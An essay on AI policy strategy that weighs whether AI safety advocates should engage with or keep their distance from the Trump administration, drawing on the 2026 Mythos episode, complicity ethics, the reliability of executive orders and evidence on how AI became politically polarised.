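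AE Studio attributed its success partly to approaching Republicans as "authentically in-group", and warned others against feigning allegiance. An official quoted in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* gives this some support, blaming the controversy over AI on how people push for policies and where those people come from. But fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey identified as conservative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many advocates came to AI through it.) If the approach needs genuine conservatives, few existing advocates can use it.

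Several writers also placed hope in Donald Trump and Elon Musk personally. AE Studio pointed to Trump's remarks that "super duper AI" was frightening, and expected Musk to bring an understanding of the danger to the administration. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) cited Trump's comment about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood loss of control, and hoped that Musk would help too.

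These hopes have mostly failed. Trump now calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Kahn lists Musk among those who phoned Trump to oppose the May order, though Musk denies killing it, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. AE Studio did warn that these were "extremely high-variance characters". The deeper mistake was to infer what people would do about AI from their remarks about its danger, since a person can find AI frightening and conclude that America must build it first.

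### Measures that serve two purposes

These writers all start from something officials already want, usually national security or a lead over China, and look for a safety measure that also serves it. Miles Brundage, in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, proposed hiring more AI experts into government, arguing that Trump could not carry out any of his agenda without them. He also suggested offering prizes and purchase guarantees for safety research, modelled on Trump's Warp Speed vaccine programme, and allowing some chip exports to authoritarian countries if the chips carried location trackers. AE Studio found lawmakers receptive to a safety research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

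The method works well for measures that serve both safety and American speed or strength. A government that tests a model for hacking ability learns something it needs for its own defence, whoever proposed the test. But the method rules out any measure that reduces American speed or strength, however much the measure improves safety. Of the three things advocates ask for, it easily allows tests before release, allows outside audits if they are quick, and excludes limits on the pace of development.

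AE Studio came close to admitting this. An "alignment tax" is the capability a system loses because its developers made it safer. AE Studio hoped for a negative tax, from techniques that make a system both safer and more capable, and bet that the Republican government would not tolerate a significant positive one. That may be right about the politics, but it is a poor basis for safety policy unless negative taxes exist, and nobody knows whether they will for the most dangerous systems.

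The method can also strengthen the case for racing. An official who takes AI seriously because China might steal it has a reason to guard it and an equally good reason to build it faster. Trump used the second reason against the May order, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he didn't want anything to get in the way of that. The order was voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, so if the China argument could stop it, the same argument could stop almost any safety measure.

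Brundage and Werner saw this danger, warning that if American AI seemed to threaten the Communist Party's survival, Beijing might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They appealed instead to Trump's wish to be remembered as a peacemaker, and proposed an "AI deal" with China that each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They thought his transactional style might help, because such a deal needs shared interests but not shared values. The proposal has held up better than most of the period. In May 2026 the two governments were considering official discussions of AI risks, and Trump afterwards said that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, though such talks fall far short of a verifiable commitment.

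Handing AI safety to security officials has another drawback. Some advocates expected the Pentagon to become an ally once the threat looked credible, and Hegseth did come to favour tighter control of models like Mythos. Yet the same department had blacklisted Anthropic for trying to limit how the military used its models. Its leaders want to keep dangerous AI from China, but they may still want no limits on their own use of it. A classified test also does little to reassure the public, since only officials can read the result.

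### What turned officials in spring 2026

The turn towards oversight in spring 2026 is the best available test of whether advocates can influence the executive. Officials might have changed their minds because someone persuaded them, because Mythos frightened them, or both.

Much of the evidence favours Mythos. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that one senior official called its arrival a "red flashing light" and that officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. An acquaintance in national security told Rinehart that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". Even Sacks, who has often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, said on his podcast that the cyber risk was "more on the real side".

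Canadian and British officials also met senior bankers about Mythos, according to Reuters' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. These officials answer to different voters and had no part in Washington's quarrels over AI. If several governments reacted in the same way at the same time, the model is a better explanation than anything American advocates had told the White House.

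Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, summarising Politico, reports that a draft order on cybersecurity was circulating in February, before the announcement on 7 April. It also reports that between late February and March, Wiles, Bessent and Vance began to receive confidential briefings on what Mythos could do and what the developers were building internally. The summary does not identify who gave them. The briefings began at about the time Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so officials did not need good relations with the company to learn about its model.

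The briefings prepared some officials to react, but they did not change the published policy before Mythos became public. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that a White House briefing helped to alarm Vance, who told the heads of the largest AI companies in April that models like Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. But the White House had published its hands-off framework on 20 March, when the private briefings were under way or already over.

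Anthropic also did much to shape the event. It chose to announce what the model could do, restricted its release and told officials how to limit the damage. Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy, but the British institute's separate evaluation gave officials a reason to believe a company with something to sell. In that sense, a company that argues for safety did move the executive. However, it did so by building a dangerous model, which non-profit advocates can't do and many of them think nobody should do.

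The effect of Anthropic's lobbying is harder to assess. After Hegseth moved against the company, it hired Brian Ballard, a lobbyist who had raised more than $50 million for Trump's 2024 campaign. It was also working with a firm founded by a veteran of Trump's first administration. But sources told Ramkumar and Hagey, in *Anthropic-CEO trifft US-Regierungsvertreter*, that Mythos had forced both sides to resume talks. A Trump adviser told Axios that there had been so many complaints that the matter went to Wiles, who was to hear Dario Amodei out and determine which claims were true. The lobbyists may have made the meeting easier to arrange, but the White House would probably have wanted it anyway.

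Existing contacts had more effect on the form of the response. From late April Cairncross's office consulted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, which commented on the planned order and listed what they could not accept. On 20 May executives read a paper copy in a government building. The resulting review was voluntary and resembled what the Commerce testing centre already did with some of the same companies. Several groups had asked the administration in 2025 to keep that centre. There is no direct evidence that their requests saved it, but if they helped, they may have been the most useful thing advocates did before Mythos, because officials in a hurry had something to build on.

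Public pressure did not stop Trump from dropping the May order. More than 60 of his allies called for testing of powerful models in the week he was due to sign it. The day after he dropped it, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Bessent and Wiles then revived the order with few substantive changes apart from cutting the review period from 90 days to 30.

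So advocates can help to move the executive, but they deserve only modest credit for what happened in the spring. Mythos caused most of the alarm, and the companies and a few senior officials decided most of the response. The people who demonstrably changed Trump's mind, first against the order and then for it, could all speak to him directly.

The July attack on Hugging Face followed a similar pattern. Raw Story relays that it deepened officials' fears of models operating outside human control, a risk that they had seen little of in the argument about Chinese competition. Officials then examined threats to power grids and water systems, sometimes with help from the National Security Agency and the CIA, and discussed biological weapons with the health department. Trump was still committed to accelerating AI development.

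### Who fills the gap

There is plenty of evidence that the executive lacks expertise. Four officials and five industry representatives told Politico in May that they feared Cairncross was moving too slowly and didn't know enough to lead on such a technical problem, according to Bianco (2026). In June, Cairncross's head of policy and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser from the tech right, were both planning to leave. Rinehart complains of a sudden influx into AI policy of people with little technical background and even less policy experience. The Commerce centre has technical staff, but Kahn notes that they may not have the classified information needed to judge some of the risks.

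Leicht argued that the tech right at least understood the technology, and its departures have left the White House with fewer people who do, which lends him some support. But some of the most effective opponents of oversight are well informed. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced AI, and Sacks correctly explained on his podcast why better coding models are also better at finding vulnerabilities. They disagree with the advocates about what to do. An advocate who stays away may therefore leave room for people who know just as much but want something else. Countering them requires influence over decisions, which technical knowledge alone does not provide.

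The premise also assumes that the gap exists because advocates stayed away. Burns was willing to serve, but the White House removed him within days. The administration therefore created some of the gap itself, and advocates can't fill that part simply by being willing to serve. His case doesn't show that others should stop applying, since officials who are short of expertise may change their minds about whom they will accept, as they did about Anthropic itself.

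## The argument for keeping a distance, premise by premise

Some people who could get a job at the testing centre think they should turn it down, and that others should refuse to advise or bargain with the administration too. Their case has four premises:

1. Cooperation lends legitimacy to an executive that does wrong elsewhere.
2. Officials can turn powers created for safety against critics, or use them to concentrate control over AI.
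3. The executive's promises do not bind it.
4. Advocates pay for access to officials with silence.

If all four premises are true, advocates who work with the executive give it respectability, power and their silence in return for promises it can break. But the premises don't all apply to the same kinds of engagement. The premise about power comes closest to applying to all of them, because even a technical test makes officials more capable. The premise about legitimacy applies mainly to endorsement and alliance, and the one about promises applies only to bargains. How much the silence matters depends on what the advocate has to keep quiet about.

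### Legitimacy and complicity

Critics of engagement often argue that anyone who helps this administration with AI shares the blame for what it does elsewhere, such as its cuts to foreign aid. This is a charge of complicity, a concept that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin tried to make precise in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that often has to deal with armed groups and abusive governments, and Goodin is a philosopher. In their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least a potential cause of the wrong.

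Two robbers who plan and carry out a theft together are therefore more than complicit, because each of them commits the wrong. A friend who forgives the robbers, or merely spends time with them, is less than complicit unless this encourages them to steal again. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

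Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong and whether it was reversible, among other things. Shared purpose is how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. If the formula is read literally, someone who shares a wrongdoer's aims but does nothing to further them would be blameworthy, so it has to apply only to people who contribute.

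A scientist at the Commerce centre who checks whether a model can break into banks contributes nothing to the aid cuts, so she isn't complicit in them, however bad they are. She only works near the people responsible. But she would bear some blame if officials used her unpublished findings to take one company's model off the market while leaving a rival's equally dangerous model alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, her responsibility might be 0.5, because she could have foreseen the misuse but didn't know of it. If the badness is 0.4, her contribution 0.5 and her shared purpose with the officials 0, her blame is 0.1.

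Now suppose a public ally praises the president on every subject and gives money to his party, and the officials she helps keep in power commit a worse wrong, with a badness of 0.8. Her responsibility is 1, but her contribution is only 0.02, because the party has many other supporters. If she shares the officials' purpose to a degree of 0.2, her blame is 0.016 + 0.2, or about 0.22. The numbers are invented, but in this example nearly all of her blame comes from sharing the officials' aims. An ally who secretly deplored those aims would score only 0.016, which is oddly low for a cynic.

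Engagement can lend the administration legitimacy only by changing what somebody believes. Few voters will think better of the president because an unknown scientist works at the Commerce Department, but some might if a famous AI researcher stood beside him at a signing ceremony. Testers can still lend a narrower kind of legitimacy, because officials can point to the centre as proof that they have AI risk under control. Since June 2026 the centre has published nothing that would let outsiders check that claim.

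Complicity can also be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may be justified if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Their example is Oskar Schindler, whose dealings with the Nazis let him save many Jews from deportation and death. MSF faced a less extreme choice in Myanmar, where it was treating up to 35,000 people for HIV. In 2014, after the charity treated people wounded in violence in Rakhine state, the government told it to leave the area. MSF decided to stay in the rest of the country even if that meant suspending its work in Rakhine and keeping quiet about what was happening there. Critics charged that its silence helped the killing continue. But speaking out might have got it expelled, and nobody else could take over its patients.

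People who defend such choices warn of "moral narcissism", in which aid workers care more about looking good than about the people they could help. Alec Walker and Alex John London reply in *Weight(s) of complicity* (2018) that neglecting complicity can also produce moral narcissism. They argue that an organisation that works alongside wrongdoers may harm other people, damage its own integrity and lose the public's trust. They doubt that there is one best way to weigh these dangers against the good an organisation can do, and suggest that a group of organisations that weigh them differently may do better than a group that all follow one rule.

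Applied to AI, this would mean that some advocates should work inside the government while others keep their distance, which seems sensible. But the case for engaging is weaker here than it was for MSF, which knew who its patients were and what would happen to them without treatment. An advocate can rarely show that a conversation with an official made a catastrophe less likely. The condition that there be no other way also matters. A tester can often meet it, because the government can't test models unless somebody works at the testing centre. An ally would have to show that general praise achieved something that tests or plain advice could not.

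### Safety powers in the wrong hands

In early May 2026, after the White House had stopped Anthropic from widening access to its Mythos model, Zvi Mowshowitz warned against giving officials such control in *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. (Prior restraint means blocking a release in advance instead of punishing any harm afterwards.) He thinks a formal process for government review of the most capable models will eventually be necessary, and may be already. But like Rinehart, he worries about officials deciding case by case, because this favours companies with connections and leaves the others unable to plan. For example, European officials wanted important European firms to have access to Mythos. Mowshowitz asked whether the White House had refused for security reasons or to punish the Europeans, which an outsider can't determine without a written standard.

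He predicted that control over releases would by default become "a tool of leverage and corruption". The export-control directive of June 2026, which covered only Anthropic's models, is the kind of selective action he had in mind. He wanted any review to go through the Commerce testing centre, whose tests had not noticeably delayed releases.

Early in 2025, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many advocates discuss strategy, raised a wider fear that American democracy was breaking down. One pointed out that Trump had dismissed 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, and argued that officials who feared retaliation would stop acting as a check on him. Another, who wrote anonymously because criticising Trump might have consequences at work, expected the country to drift towards a "hybrid regime", in which parties still contest elections, but on unequal terms,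 and civil liberties no longer protect everyone. This writer thought the owners of AI companies might then use the state to weaken anyone who tried to slow them down.

A sceptic on the forum considered much of this extremely unlikely. He did not expect Trump to seek a third term, interfere with elections or openly defy a court, and thought the press reported ordinary conduct as if it were extraordinary. On the dismissals, he argued that inspectors general only write reports, and that voters can hold the executive accountable only if the president they elect can fire the people who work in it. The contributor who had raised the dismissals answered that fear could silence people whether or not Trump acted on his threats. The sceptic agreed that people were afraid but thought indulging an unwarranted fear would encourage more of it.

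The president's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 election, which supports the sceptic's doubts about the darkest forecasts. The result is weaker evidence against the forecast of a hybrid regime, because the opposition can also win elections under such a regime. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic lends some support to the narrower fear that officials will use their powers against a company that defies them.

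The dispute over AI companies followed from this. One contributor wanted effective altruists to press Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, to stop promoting an "entente", a coalition of democracies that keeps ahead of its rivals in AI. The contributor also wanted them to cut ties with Palantir, which sells software to the military and intelligence agencies. If someone builds AGI under this president, the contributor argued, its makers' ties to the national-security agencies will matter enormously, because close ties speed up the arms race and make the winner more likely to use AGI to rule as a dictator.

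Another reader doubted that cutting ties with Palantir would delay AGI much, and thought Anthropic's leaders were unlikely to act against the company's interests just because effective altruists asked. This reader also feared what China would do if it won the race. Even in the worst case, they expected the United States to remain somewhat less dictatorial than China, and thought the country might recover fairly quickly. The first contributor replied that recovery depends on institutions still working as they do now, and they may not if rulers can use AGI to seize permanent control.

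The argument depends most on that last exchange. Countries have recovered from bad governments partly because rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do most of their work, their refusal would matter less. Someone who expects AI to be that capable before January 2029 should therefore give much less weight to America's record of recovering from its mistakes. But that person has just as much reason to fear the same technology in the hands of the Chinese government, which already faces fewer checks.

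The comparison with China also assumes that the administration is trying to keep powerful AI away from dictatorships, but its record on this is mixed. It approved large data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, although the campaign group Freedom House gives the Emirates 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. It also approved chip sales to China itself. An advocate who supports this government's AI programme in order to protect democracy is relying on officials who don't seem to share that aim consistently.

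Advocates could withhold their help, but Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that governments will bring advanced AI under national-security control whatever outsiders think, because states are powerful and the dangers are real. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism" and warns that trusting this process blindly would also be dangerous. His argument is persuasive about powers that already exist, such as the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used on Anthropic's models. No advocate could have prevented that by declining a meeting.

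Government control might also do some good. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments could keep dangerous systems from spreading widely, but could also give great power to a few bad actors and make the race more hostile. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report on the theft of model weights, the files needed to run a model. Private companies may be unable to protect the weights from a well-resourced state without the government's help.

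The reply is less persuasive about new powers, since officials may get those partly because safety advocates ask for them. If Congress sets up a licensing system at the advocates' request and officials later use it against their critics, the advocates can't say that this would have happened anyway. They can reduce the danger by asking for published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds limits on the government's use of AI, such as a requirement that AI systems refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought admits that judging this is difficult. It also suggests a non-partisan coalition of safety advocates, civil-liberties groups, constitutional lawyers and defence experts.

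So the worry about power is a strong reason not to ask for officials to be given discretionary powers, and not to supply AI they could use to control people. It is a weaker reason to refuse testing work, since tests give officials knowledge but no legal authority. It is hardly a reason to avoid engagement aimed at restraining officials. But an advocate who thinks this executive might use AI to make its own rule permanent should want the government to be worse at using AI, and almost any technical help would make it better at that.

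### Promises the executive can break

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* calls Biden's AI order the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and Trump revoked it on his first day. He has also changed course on his own policies. For example, he abandoned the May 2026 order on the day he was due to sign it. The September accord has no means of enforcement.

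An advocate who makes a concession in return for a promise has to estimate the chance that officials keep it. Suppose a promised review process is worth 10 to an advocate, and the concession gives up something worth 4. The trade looks worthwhile if the chance of getting the process is above 40%. But the process also has to last. If there is a 60% chance that the president signs the order creating it, and such orders last on average half as long as the advocate needs, the expected value is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3. That is less than the 4 given up, so the advocate should refuse.

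Whether each side can take back what it gave matters even more. An advocate who helps Congress pass preemption in return for an executive order gives up something very hard to reverse for something the president can quickly cancel. Putting preemption and the order's provisions in a single statute largely solves this, because the president can't repeal part of a statute without Congress. A lasting system for approving models before release would probably need a statute anyway, since courts are reluctant to let an agency claim powers of great economic importance that Congress hasn't clearly given it.

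Some opponents of a US-China pause also doubt that the two governments would keep their promises. They suspect that an American military or intelligence agency would secretly continue its own AI work even if the president had signed the agreement. China would be tempted to do the same, so negotiators might deliberately agree on inspections that would catch neither side. A supporter of the pause answered that even an agreement both governments cheated on would remove the hope of huge profits, which drives much of the race. But if secret programmes continued, outside researchers would be studying safety on old public models and could not see the dangerous work.

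None of this is a strong argument against engagement that brings immediate results. When a tester finds a flaw and the company fixes it, the president can't undo the fix by changing his mind. Institutions can also outlast the orders that gave them work. The Commerce centre survived the revocation of Biden's order, though with a new name and a narrower purpose. Nor is the premise specific to this president, since advocates who relied on Biden's order lost it too. Advocates should avoid making an irreversible concession before officials have done what they promised in return.

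### Silence about AI

Advocates who want access to officials may have to keep quiet about their real views on AI and their opinion of the administration. The charge of dishonesty is much stronger when they keep quiet about AI.

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe made that charge in 2023, before this administration took office. They described people who privately believed that progress towards AGI should stop but thought a stop was politically impossible. So these people campaigned for something milder and hid their belief so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every statement is true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief.

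They also argue that concealment weakens the movement. When moderate advocates hide that they would prefer a stop, the people who openly ask for one look like a fringe, and each person who stays silent makes it harder for the next to speak. Leahy and Gabe had repeatedly heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and they blamed this partly on colleagues who agreed with them in private.

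Readers of their post objected that they were stretching the word "lie". One wrote that hiding a belief may be misleading, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest at all. Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 can honestly support one of $15, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most of the accused really believed in a stop. If they didn't, their honest disagreement would be treated under the rule as evidence of secret dishonesty.

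A third reader thought the charge fitted some company leaders, and gave an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then talked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The reader considered this a lie of omission, because the senators were asking about what he left out.

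That example suggests that an adviser may choose which reasons to stress, but shouldn't leave officials with a false belief about something they rely on the adviser to explain. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, for instance, recommends "leaning into" goals that advocates share with the government, such as closer monitoring of the chip supply chain to stop smuggling to China. An advocate who favours the monitoring for that reason can honestly say so. But if the advocate also wants it because it could one day help to enforce a limit on AI development, and an official asks whether it could be used that way, the advocate has to say yes.

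Candour may even work better, as Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within as little as three years. Soares thinks softened warnings sound suspicious, because someone who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

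He applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required reports roughly like these. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that even the less explicit version had been too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors. He concedes that the veto can't show which of them was right.

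Soares's better evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national-security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is an impressive rate for a book about human extinction, but praising a book is a much smaller commitment than supporting a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public.

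The events of September 2026 are a better test of whether people lose access by speaking candidly. Amodei's essay provoked Trump's "HOAX" post, yet Tom Brown was discussing AI risks with two senior officials the next day. But Anthropic had models that the government wanted, and a researcher whom officials can easily replace has less protection. Silence is now a condition of working at the testing centre, so a researcher should take a job there only if their private work will achieve more than speaking publicly would.

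### Silence about the administration

An adviser on AI does not mislead anyone about AI by saying nothing about immigration or foreign aid. The objection to this silence is the political one that people with an audience should use it against a government they think is doing serious harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz's readers argued about this under his May 2026 post. One was amazed at how "sanguine" he was about the administration and wondered whether he was simply resigned. Another guessed that he was avoiding unnecessary fights that might distract from the ones he had chosen. A third guessed that he hoped to reach a few reasonable people in or near the government by addressing them as peers. That reader added that the administration revels in negative attention and takes it as a sign of success, so one more person berating it online would change nothing. Mowshowitz may have had other reasons.

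He wasn't silent in any case. In the post, he warned of corruption, dismissed the Pentagon's demands for obedience as "nonsense" and criticised Pete Hegseth for calling Amodei an "ideological lunatic". He attacked what officials were doing about AI and said little about most of their other actions. If that is what engagement requires, it means giving up fairly little candour.

One reader complained that Mowshowitz was soft on "monsters" and tough on people like the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, and said the same habit in the media explained why the monsters were in charge. If writers criticise only politicians who respond to criticism, their readers will get a harsher picture of the more responsive ones. That is a real problem, though blaming restrained writers for an election result is far-fetched. The claim that attacks achieve nothing also considers only their effect on the president's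 staff. Voters, judges and members of Congress hear the criticism too, and some of them can act on it.

The anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that the silence would spread to other causes. To keep their influence over AI policy, effective altruists might be tempted to drop their work on health in poor countries, which officials could brand as unpatriotic or "woke". The writer thought keeping quiet was morally wrong and would also fail, because advocates can achieve little in a country where they are no longer free to campaign. Even someone who cares only about AI therefore has a reason to object when officials threaten the courts or the press. For example, Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation only because an independent court could hear the case.

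## Who can be alienated, and what it costs

Officials may stop taking calls from an advocate who attacks them, while praising them may lose the advocate friends elsewhere. An audience is alienated when it becomes unwilling to listen or cooperate, and if the distrust lasts, it damages the advocate's reputation. People who argue about engagement tend to consider how it affects only one audience, usually the one they care about most. But an advocate has at least four: the administration, the opposition party, the public, and the advocate's own staff and supporters.

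### What each audience can withhold

The administration controls contracts, permissions and access to officials, and it can refuse access for reasons unrelated to policy. In 2026, some of Anthropic's staff asked whether Dario Amodei could see Trump. Officials discouraged the idea, and one explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*).

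The Democrats had little to withhold until November 2026, when they won both chambers of Congress and with them control of hearings and subpoenas. Shortly before the vote, Newmoney's *Τραμπ* reported that companies especially close to Trump might face especially strict scrutiny. It gave the example of Meta, which had donated millions towards the White House ballroom and made a former Trump associate its president. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) likewise found industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Both reports describe expectations, however, and Democrats have plenty of other reasons to investigate Meta. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Senator Jon Ossoff attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his victory speech. A researcher who tests models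 for the Commerce Department probably has much less to fear from him than a billionaire who gives money to Republicans.

A warning achieves little if the public doesn't trust the person giving it. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust in it. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, so an advocate who vouches for a federal test under Trump is likely to reassure more Republicans than Democrats.

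Staff and supporters can leave, or decline to join. When Anthropic backed state AI rules in 2025, Axios' *New AI battle* judged that this might help it recruit safety-minded researchers but would gain it nothing in Trump's Washington. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and The Straits Times reports that worries about advanced AI went mainstream over the following week. Coxon objected to the race between companies, not to Anthropic's dealings with Trump, but an employee who objected to those dealings could presumably draw similar attention. A company also has investors to consider, and a quarrel with the president is awkward when it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was.

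### How an issue acquires a party

AI was not a partisan subject at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

- Politicians define the problem in terms that one party already owns.
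- They choose a policy tool that one party dislikes.
- The people campaigning for a measure have known party ties.
- Lawmakers handle the issue within a field, such as criminal justice, where the parties already have fixed positions.

Early sponsors of AI bills mostly avoided these triggers. They called on academics whom both parties found credible, proposed flexible rules, and steered their bills towards less contentious policy areas. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and lawmakers moved on to stricter measures. The study may make early cooperation look easier than it was, because only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part and the case studies covered only bills that passed.

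President Biden's AI order of 2023 set off at least three of the triggers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Republicans thought he was misusing. Even Senator Mike Rounds, who was then working on AI legislation with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said there was "not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The order also dealt with discrimination and inequality, and the Republican platform of 2024 accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", according to Mondaq's *AI Under A Second Trump Administration*. Some conservatives also drew AI safety into the existing fight over free speech. A writer for The Federalist (2024) put "safety" in quotation marks, treating it as a pretext for censorship, and complained that Google had cited Biden's order when explaining how it set up its "Responsible AI" team.

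None of these complaints is about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. That fits Dean Ball's view that Biden had packaged catastrophic risk with progressive causes. Mondaq expected Trump to keep the order's national security provisions, which would have separated the two. He revoked the whole order instead, so the association was evidently strong enough to end provisions that many Republicans might have liked.

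In 2025 some AI safety advocates argued online about how lasting the damage with Republicans was. One thought advocates had simply taken technocratic proposals to whoever was in power, and that the Biden administration's adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to an issue that had been fairly neutral. Another doubted that the opposition would last, arguing that Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported, but only weakly, and that some in Congress were already working on protection for AI whistleblowers. A third, who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, blamed a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden publicly. This person said the Republican staff they spoke to, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the administration's official position.

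The doubters have mostly been right. ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*, published after the 2024 election, quotes the Democratic senator Gary Peters describing Republicans as "very interested in this topic". Trump signed his own testing order in June 2026, and that month 64% of Republicans in an advocacy group's poll favoured formal government review of the most advanced models, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* But a professional lobbyist has a reason to think lawmakers can be persuaded, and staff who wait for the president's position are of little use to advocates if that position is hostile. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale* reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House on AI in September 2026.

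The participants also disagreed about whether the order had been worth it. The former Center for AI Policy employee had advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and called it careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. The critic of the 2023 strategy answered that many people expected nothing significant from Congress, which makes executive action appealing if time is short. The former employee replied that Biden's order did not itself reduce the risk much, since a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and released it anyway. The order needed further measures to be effective, and in the former employee's view, going around legislators made those harder to pass. The critic still thought that having to report bad results gives a company a strong incentive to improve them. Advocates face much the same choice under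 Trump, with the parties reversed, because pursuing a modest order now could make a stronger law harder to pass later.

Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Vance's Paris speech, thought the movement was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but that Democrats did not care about it enough to enact its proposals when they won. He did not think a new name would help. Anyone can look up which side a person took on California's SB 1047, so an advocate who starts saying "AI security" will have to explain what has changed besides the name. He thought advocates would have to give up some of their 2023 proposals, and few were discussing which ones. He also warned them against joining environmentalists who opposed data centres, since critics could later blame the safety movement for whatever that alliance did.

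His point about renaming still seems right, but the Democrats have changed more than he expected. The day after the November 2026 election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on her party to make a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence its first priority. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Advocates whom Republicans associate with the Democrats may now gain something from that association.

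These progressives also cast doubt on a claim Ball made to 80,000 Hours in late 2025. He said that "AI doomers" were more at home on the political right, because progressive critics of AI hate technology companies too much to believe that the companies are about to build anything important. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* does describe a growing movement of AI sceptics on the right, whose concerns range from children's safety to existential threats. But Ansari wants to ban superintelligence, which would be an odd priority for someone who thought nobody could build it. AI safety doesn't seem to belong naturally to either party, and its political associations have changed a good deal within two years.

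### What endorsing Biden did to *Nature*

Good experimental evidence shows what happens when a trusted source takes sides in an election. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans online the following summer and showed a random half a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

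Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* gives informed advice by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), a large effect. Without the endorsement, Trump supporters' trust was 0.39 standard deviations below that of Biden supporters, and reading one short message made the gap about three and a half times as wide. Trump supporters' trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust that the journal gives informed advice rose only slightly, and their trust in its impartiality did not detectably rise.

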